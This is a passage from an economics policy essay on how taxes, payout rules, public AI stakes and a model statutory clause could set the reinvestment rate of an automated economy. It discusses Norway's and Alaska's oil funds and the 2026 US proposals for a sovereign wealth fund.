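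They think taxes on large inheritances would do less to discourage saving, because about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they meant to spend but didn't live long enough to. A 40% inheritance tax every 30 years reduces the return on savings by about 1.7 percentage points a year. If owners care about their heirs as much as themselves, the tax lowers the reinvestment rate from 40% to about 36%. If they don't care about their heirs at all, the reinvestment rate stays at 40%.

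#### Taxes on rents

In economics, a rent is income above what was needed to make somebody invest. Taxing land doesn't discourage investment, because landlords can't respond by making less land. But Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is at most about 5% of income, or 1 of the example economy's 20 units.

The profits of a dominant AI company may contain much larger rents, and Korinek and Lockwood would tax those heavily. But such rents are hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. If ten companies each had a one in ten chance of success, the winner's huge profit may be no more than the return investors needed to justify funding all ten. A tax that takes the winner's profit without sharing the losers' losses would discourage investors from funding similar companies in the future.

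#### Minimum spending rules

Trammell and Patel suggest extending to individuals the kind of rule that requires American foundations to spend 5% of their assets a year. Such a rule would cap reinvestment. If owners must spend a share p of their capital each year and earn a return r, they can reinvest at most 1 − p/r of their income. With a 20% return, owners would have to spend 12% of their capital a year to keep reinvestment at or below 40% of income.

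The ceiling on reinvestment changes with the return. If the return fell to 12%, owners required to spend 12% of their capital could reinvest nothing, although the best reinvestment rate for ρ = 4% and η = 2 would still be 33%. Some owners would also try to count research or other investments as spending. Trammell and Patel think people at the bottom might instead need a maximum spending rate, so that they don't sell the assets they and their children will live on.

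#### Public ownership

If the state owns machines, it can choose the reinvestment rate for its share directly. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect owners of computing hardware and robots to end up receiving nearly all income. They conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are giving everyone capital or paying everyone an income from capital taxes. The two policies affect growth differently. If the state gave half the machines to people who also reinvested 40%, the rate would stay at 40%. A basic income paid from the 25% tax would lower it to 27.5%.

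The state may get most of the benefit of public ownership well before full nationalisation. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI must become to fund a universal payment costing 11% of US GDP. AI must become 5.6 times as productive as it is today if the state receives about 15% of the income from it, but only 3.2 times if the state receives 33%. Going from 33% to full nationalisation lowers the requirement by less.

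Nayebi's formula also implies that doubling investment raises this threshold by about 27%. In the model, people still do some essential tasks, so extra machines reduce machines' share of income, and with it the state's revenue. In an AK economy, by contrast, more reinvestment gives the state more to tax later.

### Capital that can leave the country

A single country may be unable to keep a capital tax for long. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the lower-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this happens within a year.

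At the example economy's 20%, the gap takes a little over two years to open if the investor reinvests all income and nothing wears out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value each year. At that rate, the investor can also move the money that would have paid for replacements, and the gap opens in about nine months.

Labour also keeps capital from moving today, because a chip factory needs skilled workers nearby. Robot factories wouldn't need them, and some might eventually operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's control. Governments could try to punish tax havens, as the United States did in 2010 when it threatened a 30% tax on US payments to foreign banks that hid American customers' accounts. But the country that attracted the most capital could soon outgrow all the others, and might then be too powerful to punish.

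Capital flight also means that a country can lower its own reinvestment rate without lowering the world's. If a parliament taxes data centres because it thinks AI is growing dangerously fast, and the owners build them across the border instead, the danger is the same and the parliament has lost the revenue and its influence over the companies. A capital tax meant to slow AI growth therefore needs the same kind of international agreement as a limit on AI development. Trammell and Patel faintly hope that AI systems will make such agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

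Consumption taxes and land taxes avoid most of this problem, since people mostly spend money where they live and land can't move. A country acting alone should rely on these first.

### Payout rules in Norway and Alaska

Norway and Alaska have each put oil revenue into an investment fund and limited how much they withdraw each year, with different results.

In 2001, Norway's parliament adopted a rule that the government may, over time, spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. The government estimated that return at 4% a year, then lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The money goes into the general budget rather than to individuals, and pays for roughly a quarter of government spending. The fund was worth around 20 trillion kroner in 2025, so 3% was about 600 billion.

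The rule has mostly held. Governments exceeded its usual limit in some early years and during the pandemic in 2020, but it permits extra spending in a downturn, and in 2024 and 2025 they planned to spend less than 3%. No court enforces the rule, and it has lasted because the main parties accept it.

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, under a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend because oil revenue had collapsed. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators had to approve the dividend each year regardless of the formula. According to the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which cites Alaska as a model, residents received $3,284 each in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

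A 2018 Alaska law limited total withdrawals from the state's Permanent Fund, and the limit is now 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. Legislators have largely kept to it, but they decide every year how to divide the money between dividends and public services. The protection for the fund has therefore outlasted the protection for dividends. A law that sets a floor for consumption should make the payment automatic, so that cutting it requires a new law and not just a smaller budget.

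Neither rule would suit a fast-growing economy. The table applies them to the example economy, as if one public fund owned all the machines.

| Payout rule | Paid out in a year, per 100 units of capital | Reinvestment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's principle, spend the expected return | 20 | 0% |
| Norway's current figure, 3% of the fund | 3 | 85% |
| Alaska's limit, 5% of the average value over five earlier years | about 3.2 | about 84% |
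| 5% of the fund's current value | 5 | 75% |
| 60% of net output | 12 | 40% |

Norway's rule is to spend only the expected real return on its fund, which it estimates at 3% a year. If capital in an automated economy earned 20%, a country that followed the principle would spend the whole return and reinvest none of it, while a country that copied the 3% figure would reinvest 85% of the return without having debated that rate. Alaska bases its payout on the fund's average value over several past years, which protects the budget from bad years on the stock market but lowers the payout by about a third when the fund is growing by nearly 17% a year.

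The last rule, a share of net output, fits the theory better. With ρ = 4% and η = 2, halving the return from 20% to 10% lowers the best reinvestment rate only from 40% to 30%. After that fall, paying out 60% of net output would keep the reinvestment rate at 40%, a modest error, while paying out 12% of capital would exceed what the economy produced. But income is easier to manipulate than the size of the fund, so an independent statistics office should measure it.

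Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of foreign companies and can sell shares to pay for public services without any company investing less. A national fund that owned nearly all the machines would have almost nobody to sell to, so any payout would have to come out of what the machines produced that year.

### The American proposals of 2026

Several American politicians and companies proposed public stakes in AI companies in 2026. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and gives no payout rate.

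OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). President Trump had been discussing voluntary stakes with AI companies, but the White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

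A 5% stake in OpenAI would have given the public nothing to consume unless the government sold the shares, because the company was still spending more than it earned and had no profit to distribute. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would then gain financially from helping the company grow. That is a reason to keep whoever manages the stake out of decisions about safety rules.

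Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on June 18. AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would have to issue new shares to a public fund until it owned half of each company. The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists provided by congressional leaders, and the commissioners would vote the fund's shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that a 5% payout would give every American more than $1,000 a year at first.

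Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In August the Congressional Research Service still described it as a proposal and said that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

#### What the Sanders bill would do to the rate

The bill sets a payout of 5% of the fund's market value and bars any payout that would require selling shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, though he accepted that many AI companies aren't profitable. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of the same kind, so if the fund's half is worth $7 trillion, a 5% payout would require about $700 billion a year in dividends to all shareholders. That is more than the $650 billion that the largest technology firms committed to capital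 spending for 2026.

A 5% payout could therefore force a large cut in reinvestment. But that payout might never happen, because the bill only authorises Congress to spend the money, and Congress could approve less, as legislators do in Alaska. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* says the fund will distribute 5%, which makes the payout sound more certain than it is under the bill.

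The commissioners would have half the votes in every large AI company, so they would have great influence over how much each one reinvested. The bill tells them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not how to weigh consumption now against growth later. It also forbids them to vote in ways that coordinate competing companies, which would probably stop them from holding all AI companies to a common reinvestment rate, even to prevent a dangerous race.

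Another provision would discourage investment directly by requiring any company that issued new shares after the first transfer to give the fund an equal number for free. A company that sold 100 million shares to build a data centre would have to issue 200 million. This would be much more expensive for companies that rely on outside money for research than for those that could pay from their profits. The one-time tax wouldn't discourage investment in this way if investors believed it would never be repeated.

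### A model clause

A better law would state its target reinvestment rate and derive the taxes and payouts from it. The clause below does this for the example economy. It assumes that parliament has chosen a ρ of 4% and an η of 2, and that the economy now reinvests 26%, as it did when workers earned 12 of the 20 units and owners 8.

Raising the reinvestment rate from 26% to 40% in a single year would lower consumption from 14.8 units to 12.6. If the rate rises by 3 percentage points a year instead, it reaches 40% after five years and consumption never falls, because each year's growth more than covers the extra investment. A strict floor on consumption therefore need not prevent the increase.

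The clause ties reviews to growth as well as to the calendar, because output rises by half in about five years at 8% growth but in less than three at 16%. Parliament votes on ρ and η rather than on a timetable of future rates, because groups tend to want to change such timetables later (see "Giving the decision to voters, governments or trustees").

The rate adjusts gradually to the risk of catastrophe so that nobody can change it much by nudging an estimate past a threshold. With these values, a 1% chance of extinction each time the economy doubles lowers the best rate to about 23%, a drop of 1.7 percentage points for each 0.1 percentage points of risk.

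1. *Starting rate.* The target reinvestment rate is 40% of net output. The Board shall move the actual rate towards the target by no more than 3 percentage points a year.

2. *Measurement.* The statistics office shall publish investment, depreciation and net output each year. It shall list safety research separately, and also any resources that AI systems use for their own ends. Safety research does not count towards the target, and Parliament shall set a minimum for it.

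3. *Floor for consumption.* Consumption per person shall not fall below its level in the year before this Act, and every resident shall be able to consume at least half the average. The Treasury shall make the necessary payments each year without a further vote. If the floor and the target conflict, the Board shall lower the target, but the floor never requires the country to run down its capital.

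4. *Means.* If owners reinvest too little, the Treasury shall invest the difference through a public fund, which it shall finance with a consumption tax. If they reinvest too much, they shall pay the excess into a fund that distributes it equally to all residents.

5. *Review.* The Board shall recalculate the target every year and publish its working. Parliament shall vote on ρ and η every five years, or when net output has risen by half since the last vote, if that comes first. Until it votes, the target may fall but not rise.

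6. *Triggers.* The Board shall recalculate the target within three months if the return on capital differs from its forecast by more than 5 percentage points. It shall lower the target by 1.7 percentage points for each 0.1 percentage points of estimated extinction risk per doubling of the economy. If that risk exceeds 1%, or if AI systems use more than 1% of net output for their own ends, Parliament shall meet within 30 days to decide whether growth may continue.
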